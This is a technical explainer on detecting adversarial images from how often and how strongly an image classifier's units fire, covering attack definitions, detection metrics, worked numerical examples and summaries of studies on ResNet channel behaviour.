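# Detecting adversarial images from how often and how strongly a classifier's units fire

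## Adversarial images and the units inside a classifier

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic, and anyone with access to the network can read the intermediate results. If the alteration changes the image's predicted class, it must also change some of these results. One family of detectors tries to catch adversarial images from such changes. This can work only if the results are also unusual compared with those that ordinary images produce, including ordinary images of the class the attacker is aiming for.

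Researchers test these detectors on a few public image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as trucks, frogs and airplanes. SVHN contains house-number digits from street photographs, STL-10 contains somewhat larger colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST is the easiest of these. Carlini and Wagner (2017) cautioned in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* against judging a defence on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

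### From pixels to a predicted class

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue intensity for each pixel. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1.

The first layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters over the image. A typical filter has a 3 × 3 patch of weights for each of the three colours, or 27 weights in total, plus a constant called the bias. At each position, the network multiplies the 27 image values under the filter by the matching weights, then adds up the products and the bias. Each filter produces a grid of these sums, called a channel. If a filter's weights match a vertical edge, its sums are large wherever the image has a vertical edge.

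Next comes the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit), $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. It keeps positive sums as they are and sets negative ones to zero. Later layers do the same thing again, except that their filters run over the channels of the previous layer instead of over the three colours. In general, if $h_{i-1}$ stands for all the numbers that come out of one layer, the next layer outputs

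$$h_i = \max(0,\; W_i h_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Here $W_i$ contains the weights of that next layer and $b_i$ its biases. Real networks add further steps, such as rescaling the sums before the ReLU. ResNet-18, a common network analysed in *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025), has 64 channels in its first layer and 512 in its last block of layers.

At the end of ResNet-18, the network averages each of the 512 grids over all its positions, which leaves one number per channel. Suppose a channel's grid were only 2 × 2, with the sums −1.2, 0.4, 2.0 and −0.3. After the ReLU these are 0, 0.4, 2.0 and 0, and their average is 0.6. The last layer is linear: for each of the ten classes it takes a weighted sum of the 512 averages. If the weight from this channel to "frog" is 1.5, the channel adds 0.9 to the frog score. These ten scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the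 predicted class. (A further function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, but it doesn't change which class comes first.)

Some networks have fully connected layers near the end, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer and outputs a single number. The CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) has two such layers with 256 neurons each. Here, a "unit" means either one neuron in a fully connected layer or one channel in a convolutional layer. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition but calls a unit a "node".

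A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. For a channel, this is usually the average over its grid. A unit fires when its activation is above a stated threshold, often zero. Its activation frequency is the share of images in a set on which it fires, and its average activation is its mean activation over the set. Zero is a natural threshold for a neuron with a ReLU, which outputs either zero or a positive number. It is a much weaker test for a channel, because a single positive position is enough to raise the grid's average above zero.

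### What counts as an adversarial image

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a clean definition. Let $g_k(x)$ be the classifier's score for class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial image for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \quad d(x, z) \leq \epsilon, \quad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

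An adversarial image is a valid image that the classifier assigns to a wrong class and whose distance from the original is within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. An attack is targeted if it has to reach one particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

Two distances $d$ matter here. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any pixel value, $\max_i |x_i - z_i|$, so a limit on it lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - z_i)^2}$, so a limit on it allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

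The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031: each colour value may move by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at this size, and it is still a standard setting in 2026. It's worth checking the budget before comparing any two results, for a few reasons:

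- The definition says nothing about what the altered image really shows. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that the budget has to be small enough for the true label to stay the same. At the extreme, as Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey.
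- A budget that suits one collection may be far too large for another. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so digits stay readable under quite large changes, and 0.3 is a common budget there. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues allow up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10 as well, almost ten times the usual amount. They describe this as a relatively strong regime that serves as a stress test.
- L2 and L-infinity budgets are hard to compare. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use 8/255 for their L-infinity attacks and 3.0 for their L2 attacks, so the L2 attacker has considerably more room by this measure.

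*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the weighted sum inside a single unit to explain why such small changes matter. If a unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker can increase the sum by $\epsilon m n$ by raising each input by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the budget stays the same. For a neuron connected to all 3,072 values with weights of average size 0.01, a budget of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 0.96, which could easily be enough to make a silent unit fire. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. A first-layer filter with only 27 inputs shifts far less (about 0.008 with the same weights), so one might expect larger disturbances deeper in the network, where units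 combine many small shifts.

### The attacks

Most attacks work with a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and with its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose a little. Eight names recur in the literature on these detectors:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step: $x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.
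- PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues used up to 20 steps on CIFAR-10, from a random starting point.
- APGD (Auto-PGD), from Croce and Hein, is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best image so far. One version, APGD-DLR, uses a loss that stays the same if all the logits grow by a common factor. This helps because the standard loss can have a gradient of practically zero when the classifier is very confident.
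- AutoAttack, from the same paper, runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of APGD, a further gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of robustness.
- CW, after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the change and $f$ falls to zero or below once the target class wins. A search over $c$ balances the two terms. The attacker can also demand that the wrong class win by a set margin.
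- SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack, estimates the gradient. It compares the classifier's outputs at pairs of nearby points in random directions and averages the differences.
- Square, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, is a random search. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the loss improves, and uses smaller squares as it goes on.
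- SIT (structure invariant transformation) cuts the image into blocks, gives each block its own random change, such as a flip or a shift, and averages the gradient over many such variants before each step. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, call the transformation SIT and the attack SIA, but detection papers use both names for the attack.

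FGSM, PGD, APGD and CW need the gradients of the classifier under attack, which in practice requires access to its weights ("white-box" access). AutoAttack needs them too, except for its Square component. SPSA and Square are "black-box" attacks because they need only the classifier's output scores. SIT also counts as black-box, even though it uses gradients, because the attacker computes them on a different model and relies on the resulting image fooling the target too, as adversarial images often do.

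Gradient-free attacks are useful for checking defences, because a defence can make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial images that fool the classifier. Uesato and colleagues found this with PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The defended classifier's accuracy under attack was 75% in the original style of evaluation but below 10% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack.

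### What a detector adds

A classifier can be hardened against adversarial images, usually by training it on them, but this lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, when it also reached 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Later classifiers are more robust. The best of ten that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, kept 70.69% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk over the years but is still substantial.

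A detector can work without changing the classifier. It computes a suspicion score for each input and flags the input as adversarial if the score is above a threshold. The system can then reject the image or pass it to a person. An attacker now has to make the classifier choose the wrong class while keeping the score below the threshold.

A fixed attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack also tries to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker typically adds the detector's score to the loss, so that each step moves the image towards the wrong class and also makes it look less suspicious. For detectors that are themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner merge the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", which the network outputs whenever the detector would flag the image. Any ordinary attack that makes this merged network output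 a chosen wrong class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

They also separate attackers by what they know. One attacker is unaware of the detector, another has all its parameters, and a third knows the detection method and how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have its parameters. The third attacker can train a similar detector, make images that evade it, and hope they also evade the original. A detector that fails against the unaware attacker has a serious flaw, but passing this test is little evidence that it would withstand the other two.

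### Reading the results

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores 1,000 benign images (ones nobody has altered to cause a mistake) and 100 adversarial images that all fool the classifier.

| Suspicion score | Benign images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 90 | 35 |
| Low | 900 | 25 |

If the detector flags only high scores, it flags 10 of the 1,000 benign images, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. It catches 40 of the 100 adversarial images, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 40%. The bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the detector accepts, is 60%. Lowering the threshold to flag medium scores as well raises the TPR to 75% and reduces the bypass rate to 25%, but it also raises the FPR to 10%. A TPR therefore means little without its FPR, and papers commonly report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 5%.

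AUC (the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. For the table, it is about 84%. Chance is 50%, and a lower value means adversarial images tend to look less suspicious than benign ones.

Although this detector has an AUC of 84%, it catches only 40% of adversarial images at a 1% false-positive rate. Low false-positive rates matter because adversarial images are presumably rare in most settings. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, then among a million images the detector would catch 400 of the 1,000 adversarial ones at this threshold and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 96% of its alarms would be false.

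The bypass rate is often 100% minus the TPR, as it is here, but not always. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use clean images to set a separate threshold for each predicted class, and they count bypasses using those thresholds, so their bypass rate and their TPR at 5% FPR may not add up to exactly 100%. They also keep only images that reach the target class and stay within the budget. Without the first check, a failed attack that the detector missed would count against the detector even though the classifier got the image right, and a failed attack that the detector flagged would count in its favour.

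## How firing frequency and average activation are measured

Let $S$ be a set of $|S|$ images, and let $a_j(x)$ be the activation of unit $j$ on image $x$. The unit's activation frequency and average activation over the set are

$$f_j(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}[a_j(x) > t], \qquad \mu_j(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} a_j(x).$$

Here $t$ is the firing threshold, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. For a channel, $a_j(x)$ is the average over its grid.

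*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses this average. Reducing each grid to one number is still common, and *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) does it before its detector reads anything from the classifier.

Two neurons can have the same average activation but fire at different frequencies. Suppose one neuron outputs 0, 0, 0.2, 0 and 3.0 on five images, and another outputs 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. Both average 0.64, but with a threshold of zero, the first fires on 40% of the images and the second on all of them. For a neuron with a ReLU and a zero threshold, the average is the frequency times the mean activation on the images where the neuron fires (for the first neuron, 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64). So if an attack raises a neuron's average, the neuron may be firing more often, more strongly, or both.

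### Where to put the threshold

The simplest rule counts any nonzero output as firing. Ben Hmida and colleagues' DeepProv system, which compares a network's behaviour on benign and adversarial images, uses a yes-or-no test that typically depends on the layer's activation function. With a ReLU, the test most naturally means "anything above zero". But some of the layers they analyse are convolutions with no ReLU directly after them. Their raw sums are almost never exactly zero, so a nonzero rule would count nearly every channel as firing on every image.

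Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, and Bai and colleagues both use a relative threshold, counting a channel as firing if its average exceeds 1% of the largest channel average. They apply it to the 512 channels just before the last layer of ResNet-18. If the largest average is 4.0, the threshold is 0.04, which excludes channels whose average is barely above zero because of weak activation at a few positions. Neither paper says whether the largest value comes from the same image or from the whole set. This matters if an attack makes activations larger overall. If every activation on an image doubled, a threshold taken from that image would also double and the same channels would fire, whereas a threshold taken from the whole set would stay about the same and more channels would fire.

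Other rules are applied to the grid before averaging. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, call a channel active if at least one position exceeds a threshold, and densely active if at least a set share of positions do (95% in their experiments). Ben Hmida and Khan, in their work on NeuroTrace, keep a unit if the norm of its response reaches a threshold $\tau$, but they give no value for $\tau$.

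These rules give different results even on tiny grids. The table compares them on three made-up channels with four positions each, where the largest channel average in the layer is 4.0 and the norm threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Channel A: 0, 0.4, 2.0, 0 | Channel B: 0.02, 0, 0, 0 | Channel C: 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any position above zero | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Average above 1% of the largest | Fires | Silent | Fires |
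| At least 95% of positions above zero | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| L2 norm of the grid at least 0.5 | Fires | Silent | Silent |

*Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Akumu, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) describes two more rules, both from earlier work, for deciding whether a unit has fired. DeepXplore, a tool for testing networks, uses one preset threshold, while FakeSpotter, a detector of fake content, derives a threshold for each layer from average activations on training images. Firing frequencies from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used the same rule on the same kind of layer.

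A bad threshold can also erase the difference in firing frequency between benign and adversarial images. If a unit fires on every image in both sets, its frequency is 100% in each, and only the strength of its response can help a detector. Carletti and colleagues found channels that were densely active on every image in a dataset of ordinary images. Adversarially trained networks had more of these channels than normally trained ones, across all the architectures and datasets they tried. A firing threshold that works on a normally trained classifier may therefore be much less informative on an adversarially trained one.

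### Keeping more than one number per unit

Ben Hmida and Khan store the mean, L2 norm and sparsity ratio of each unit's response to an image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. They don't define the sparsity ratio, but it is presumably the share of values that are zero.

For channel A in the table, the mean is 0.6, the norm is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 2.04$ and the sparsity ratio is 0.5. A channel with 0.6 at all four positions has the same mean, but its norm is 1.2 and its sparsity ratio is 0. The norm and sparsity ratio therefore help distinguish a strong response in one part of the image from a weak response everywhere. They add almost nothing for a neuron in a fully connected layer, which outputs a single number. Its norm is the absolute value of that number, and its sparsity ratio is either 0 or 1.

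I̶n practice the norm has a drawback as a firing test, because it grows with the size of the grid.

A channel with a value of 0.6 at every position has a norm of 4.8 on an 8 × 8 grid and 19.2 on a 32 × 32 grid. Early layers usually have larger grids, so their channels reach a single network-wide $\tau$ more easily.

Ben Hmida and Khan also write the rule inconsistently. In one place they apply $\tau$ to the norm of the three-number summary, which includes the sparsity ratio. If that ratio is the share of zeros, a channel whose activations are all zero has the summary (0, 0, 1), whose norm is 1, so it would pass any threshold up to 1. This is probably a notation error, since elsewhere they describe the rule as a test of activation magnitude. They leave isolating the unit summaries' contribution to detection for future work.

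### Which images to compare with

A unit that responds to wheels should fire more often on trucks than on frogs, so researchers often compute firing frequency and average activation separately for each class. If $S_c$ contains the images in $S$ that the classifier assigns to class $c$, the frequency and average for class $c$ are $f_j(S_c)$ and $\mu_j(S_c)$.

Yan and colleagues group images by their true class instead. For each class, they average each channel over all test images of that class, then divide by the largest absolute average. This is a sensible way to study what an attack changes, but a detector can't use it because the true class of an incoming image is unknown. Bai and colleagues face the same problem in their defence, which reweights channels by class. They use the true label in training and the predicted class at test time.

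Grouping images by true class or by predicted class can change the result a lot. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of benign frogs, 10% of benign trucks, and 20% of frogs that an attacker has altered so that the classifier labels them trucks. The unit's firing frequency on the altered frogs is 70 percentage points lower than on benign frogs, but only 10 points higher than on benign trucks. A detector that compares each image with benign images of its predicted class can use only the 10-point difference.

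Measuring a unit's firing frequency without separating images by class can create a spurious difference between benign and adversarial sets. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of images that the classifier calls frogs and on 10% of all others, altered or not. In a benign set with ten equally common classes, its overall frequency is 18%. If an attack makes the classifier call half of the adversarial images frogs, the overall frequency on the adversarial set is 50%, even though the unit fires on them as often as it does on benign images with the same predicted class.

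Splitting by class leaves fewer images for each estimate. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so an estimate of a true firing frequency of 10% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. With 50 images per class, the standard error is about 4 points. An error that large can hide many real differences, and with hundreds of units, some will seem to differ by chance.

### From a set to a single image

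A detector has to judge a single image, but a neuron's firing frequency is defined only over multiple images. On one image, the neuron either fires or doesn't. A channel provides somewhat more information because it has a fraction of active positions, but a 4 × 4 grid allows only 17 different fractions, and neighbouring positions tend to be active together.

Researchers who have both the original and the attacked image can compare them directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) does this with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of values, most of them zero. One of its measures is the overlap between the features active on the two images, using a threshold of 0.001. It makes the same comparison for images with added noise as a control, since any alteration will change some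 activations. A detector never has the original, so its score must be computed from the received image alone.

One such score is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a neuron fires on a share $p$ of benign images and a share $q$ of adversarial ones. If it fires on a new image, that result is $q/p$ times as likely for an adversarial image as for a benign one. If it stays silent, the ratio is $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Here are three hypothetical neurons:

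| Neuron | Fires on benign images | Fires on adversarial images | Ratio if it fires | Ratio if silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 2.00 |

If the neurons fire independently of one another within each kind of image, the detector can multiply their ratios. An image on which neurons 1 and 2 fire and neuron 3 is silent scores 2.00 × 1.20 × 2.00 = 4.8. An image on which only neurons 2 and 3 fire scores 0.89 × 1.20 × 0.75 ≈ 0.8, which is slight evidence that it is benign. In practice one adds logarithms instead of multiplying:

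$$s(x) = \sum_j \left[ z_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j} + (1 - z_j)\log\frac{1-q_j}{1-p_j} \right],$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ fires on $x$ and 0 otherwise.

For a single neuron that fires more often on adversarial images, the score's AUC is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q - p)$, where $q$ and $p$ are the neuron's firing frequencies on adversarial and clean images. Neuron 1 fires twice as often on adversarial images, but its AUC is only 55%. The AUC for all three neurons together is about 65%.

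If a unit never fires on the benign set, $p = 0$ and the ratio is infinite. But zero firings in 1,000 images is compatible with a true frequency of up to about 0.3%, so if the unit fires on 5% of adversarial images, the true ratio could be as low as about 17. A common fix is to add one to the number of firings and two to the number of images before calculating the frequency.

The likelihood ratio also requires adversarial images to estimate $q$, and these may not resemble the next attack. Akumu and colleagues describe an alternative that needs only a background set $B$ of known inputs, such as benign images. It ranks the new activation against the stored ones:

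$$p_j(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{b \in B : a_j(b) \geq a_j(x)\}}{|B| + 1}.$$

This is an empirical p-value (unrelated to the frequency $p$ above). If 19 of 999 benign images activate the unit at least as strongly as the new image does, the p-value is 20/1,000 = 0.02. With 512 units, an ordinary image should produce about ten values this low, so a single low value is weak evidence and a detector has to combine many values.

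This formula handles ties poorly, and ReLU units produce many ties at zero. Suppose a unit outputs zero on 600 of the 999 benign images and also on the new one. Every stored value is then at least as large as the new one, so the p-value is 1. That wrongly suggests an unusually weak response, when zero is the unit's most common output. Akumu and colleagues replace the single p-value with a range, which in this example runs from about 0.4, the share of stored values that are strictly larger, to 1. They also store a histogram for each unit instead of the raw activations, which cut memory use by about 30% in their tests.

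### One hundred weak signals

Average activation raises the same difficulty. Suppose a unit's activation is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 on benign images and 1.2 on adversarial ones, and a standard deviation of 1.0 on both. (This is a simplification, because a real ReLU unit can't output negative numbers.) With 1,000 separate images in each set, the difference of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

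As a detector, though, the unit is almost useless. The difference between a random adversarial activation and a random benign one has mean 0.2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 56\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Even an activation of 2.0, a full standard deviation above the benign average, is only about 1.2 times as likely for an adversarial image. Collecting more images would pin down the two averages more precisely, but it wouldn't reduce the overlap between the two distributions.

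Adding up many units can separate benign from adversarial images much better than a single unit does. The sum of 100 independent units like this one averages 100 on benign images and 120 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{100} = 10$ because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The gap is now two standard deviations instead of 0.2, and the AUC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 92\%$.

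But units in a real network aren't independent. A high-contrast image, for instance, might raise many of them at once. If every pair of units has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the sum is

$$100 + 100 \times 99 \times 0.1 = 1{,}090,$$

so the standard deviation is about 33, and the gap of 20 is only about 0.6 standard deviations.

| Score | Gap in standard deviations | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
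|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.2 | 56% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 100 independent units | 2.0 | 92% | 37% |
| Sum of 100 units with pairwise correlation 0.1 | 0.6 | 67% | 4.3% |

A correlation of 0.1 would be easy to overlook on a scatter plot, but it removes most of the benefit of having 100 units. Adding more units of the same kind leaves the AUC at about 67%, because the fluctuation they share never cancels. There is some direct evidence that channels overlap in what they compute. Carletti and colleagues grouped channels whose grids were nearly proportional (cosine similarity above 0.95) and counted each group as one effective channel. Adversarially trained networks had more of these redundant channels than normally trained ones.

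The direction of the changes matters too. If an attack raises 50 of the units by 0.2 and lowers the other 50 by 0.2, with the same correlation of 0.1, a detector can subtract the second group's sum from the first's. This cancels the variation shared by all the units and gives an AUC of about 93%, slightly better than with independent units. A detector built with knowledge of which units an attack raises and which it lowers may therefore do much better than one that only measures total activation.

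Plots of averages are therefore hard to interpret. Ben Hmida and colleagues, for example, draw box plots of activations for each layer after averaging over the benign or the adversarial images. The height of a box then reflects how much units differ from one another, because averaging removes the variation between images, which determines the AUC. The same rise from 1.0 to 1.2 could also occur if activations jumped by 10 on 2% of adversarial images and didn't change on the rest. The unit's AUC would then be only 51%, but a detector could catch that 2% with almost no false alarms. Telling these cases apart requires the activations on individual images, or at least the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

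## What an attack does to individual units

### Why some units have to change

ResNet-18's last layer takes only the 512 channel averages as input, so an attack must change some of them to change the label. The size of the change needed can be calculated with simple algebra.

Let $h_j$ be channel $j$'s average on the original image and $h'_j$ its average on the attacked one. Let $w_{cj}$ and $w_{kj}$ be the channel's weights to the true class $c$ and to a wrong class $k$. If $c$ originally beats $k$ by a margin of $m$, then $k$ comes out ahead only if

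$$\sum_j (w_{kj} - w_{cj})(h'_j - h_j) > m.$$

Suppose the margin is 5 and every channel's two weights differ by 0.1. The attacker could satisfy the inequality by shifting all 512 channels by about 0.1 each, always in the direction that helps $k$, or by shifting ten channels by a little over 5 each. The first change might be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between images, while the second would be easy to detect.

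It also covers only the numbers that the last layer reads. Earlier layers filter their input position by position, so an attack could rearrange the values in a channel's grid without changing their average and still affect every later layer.

A more serious limit is that a detector never has the original image. It can only compare $h'$ with the activations that benign images produce, and the inequality doesn't say how that comparison will come out. In this hypothetical example with three channels, an attacker wants the classifier to label a frog as a truck:

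| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Truck logit minus frog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck weight minus frog weight | −2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Original frog | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Typical benign truck | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Attacked frog, version A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attacked frog, version B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Both attacks succeed. Version A leaves channel 1 almost as active as it was on the frog, which is unusual for a truck, so a detector could use that channel to flag the image. Version B produces exactly the activations of a typical truck, so a detector that reads only these three numbers could not flag it without also flagging the typical truck. Version B also changes the activations more in total (by 2.1, against 1.6 for version A), so the size of the change is a poor guide to how detectable an attack is.

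Only experiments can show whether an attacker with a small budget can get from the frog to version B. Most studies of individual units don't show this, because they compare attacked images with their originals or with benign images of the true class. These comparisons show which way the units' activations change, but not how typical the resulting activations are for the new label.

### Flatter firing and stronger activations

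In a 2021 paper, Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 (an older convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, attacked the test images with 20-step PGD, and recorded the average activation of each of the 512 channels just before the last layer. On normally trained networks, these averages were generally higher for attacked images than for benign ones. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, mostly by lowering the averages on attacked images.

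An attack also changes how often channels fire. Bai and colleagues ranked the channels of ResNet-18 by how often each fired on benign images of a single class. Under attack, the top-ranked channels fired less often and the rarely used ones fired more often, so firing became more uniform. They saw this in every class. After adversarial training, the firing patterns on benign and attacked images were much closer, but some rarely used channels (roughly those ranked 350 to 500) still fired on attacked images.

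More uniform firing sounds like a useful warning sign, but it could appear even if every attacked image looked perfectly normal for its new label. Suppose each of the ten classes has its own group of channels, which fire on 90% of that class's images and on 10% of all others. On benign airplanes, the airplane channels fire 90% of the time and the rest 10%. Now suppose an attack spreads the airplanes evenly over the nine other classes and makes each one look just like a benign member of its new class. The airplane channels now fire on 10% of the images, and every other group fires on

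$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 90\% + \tfrac{8}{9} \times 10\% \approx 19\%.$$

The gap between the most and least active groups has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 9, even though none of the images is unusual. Bai and colleagues compared attacked images with benign images of the same true class, so their plots don't rule this out.

The higher averages are harder to explain. In the same example, the overall firing rate is 18% both before and after the attack, so mixing classes wouldn't raise activations overall. One plausible cause is that PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has flipped, which could push the wrong class's channels beyond their usual range. If so, an attacker could avoid much of the effect by stopping earlier.

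### Channels for and against the true class

Yan and colleagues, also in 2021, sorted the channels of a ResNet-18 by their last-layer weight to the true class. In a normally trained network, benign CIFAR-10 images activated the channels with positive weights often and strongly, while attacked images tended to amplify the channels with negative weights, which lower the true class's logit. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) describes the attack as over-activating the negative-weight channels and under-activating the positive-weight ones.

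Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since a weighted sum falls only if inputs with negative weights rise or inputs with positive weights fall. An attack could instead leave the true class's logit unchanged and raise another class's, so the result is also evidence of what PGD does in practice.

The normally trained network classified none of the attacked images correctly. An adversarially trained one classified 46.6% correctly, and its channels responded much more similarly to benign and attacked images. But around 150 of the channels with the lowest weights were still much more active on attacked images.

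The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack also varied widely by class. It was 69.0% for "automobile" and 16.7% for "cat". For automobiles, the most active channels were usually those with the largest weights to "automobile". For cats, the most active channels ranked between 26th and 125th by weight. Yan and colleagues suggested that this mismatch between activations and weights makes a class easier to attack. But two classes are weak evidence, and cats might be easier to attack simply because they look like dogs.

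In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) measured the shift more directly. They ranked units by their importance to each class, for example by how far the class's logit falls when the unit is switched off. Then they attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 50-step PGD and compared each unit's activation before and after. The table gives the average change over the five classifiers.

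| Units important to | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33% | −48% |
| The wrong class predicted after the attack | +33% | n/a |
| The remaining classes | +0.2% | −4% |
| No class in particular | −0.2% | −12% |

The true class's units lost more activation in failed attacks than in successful ones, so a drop in those units evidently isn't enough to flip the label. The rise in another class's units sets successful attacks apart. The images differ too, since attacks presumably fail more often on images that start with a large margin. The averages also hide wide variation across the five classifiers, with the fall in the true class's units in successful attacks ranging from 18% to 63%.

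On average, about two thirds of the true class's activation remains after an attack, as in version A of the frog example. This is encouraging for detection, but Kulkarni and Weng measured the changes relative to the original images. They didn't check whether the remaining activation is unusual for benign images of the predicted class, which often share features with the true class.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019), Xu, Liu and colleagues used network dissection, which labels a channel with a concept, such as "lamp", if its most active regions overlap with hand-marked lamps in a large set of images. When an attack changed the prediction from table lamp to studio couch, lamp channels in the last block of a ResNet-152 weakened and sofa channels strengthened. When an attack changed the prediction from airliner to seashore, airplane channels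 weakened and beach channels strengthened. A channel for the colour blue barely changed, since both the sky and the sea are blue.

Xu and colleagues also scored every channel's sensitivity to attack. They marked the positions where a channel's activation was in the top 5% of its values over the whole dataset, then measured how much the marked positions changed between the original and the attacked image. The most sensitive channels tended to be ones with a recognisable concept, and this tendency was stronger in deep layers than in shallow ones. The score can pick up changes that a channel average misses, such as a region of high activation moving from one corner to another. A detector can't compute it because it doesn't have the original image.

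### Defences that suppress channels

Both 2021 studies proposed defences based on their observations, so how well the defences work also tests the observations. Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), from Bai and colleagues, adds a small linear classifier inside the network, which predicts the class from the channel averages. The network then multiplies each channel by the classifier's weight for that class. This is meant to shrink unimportant channels before an attack can use them.

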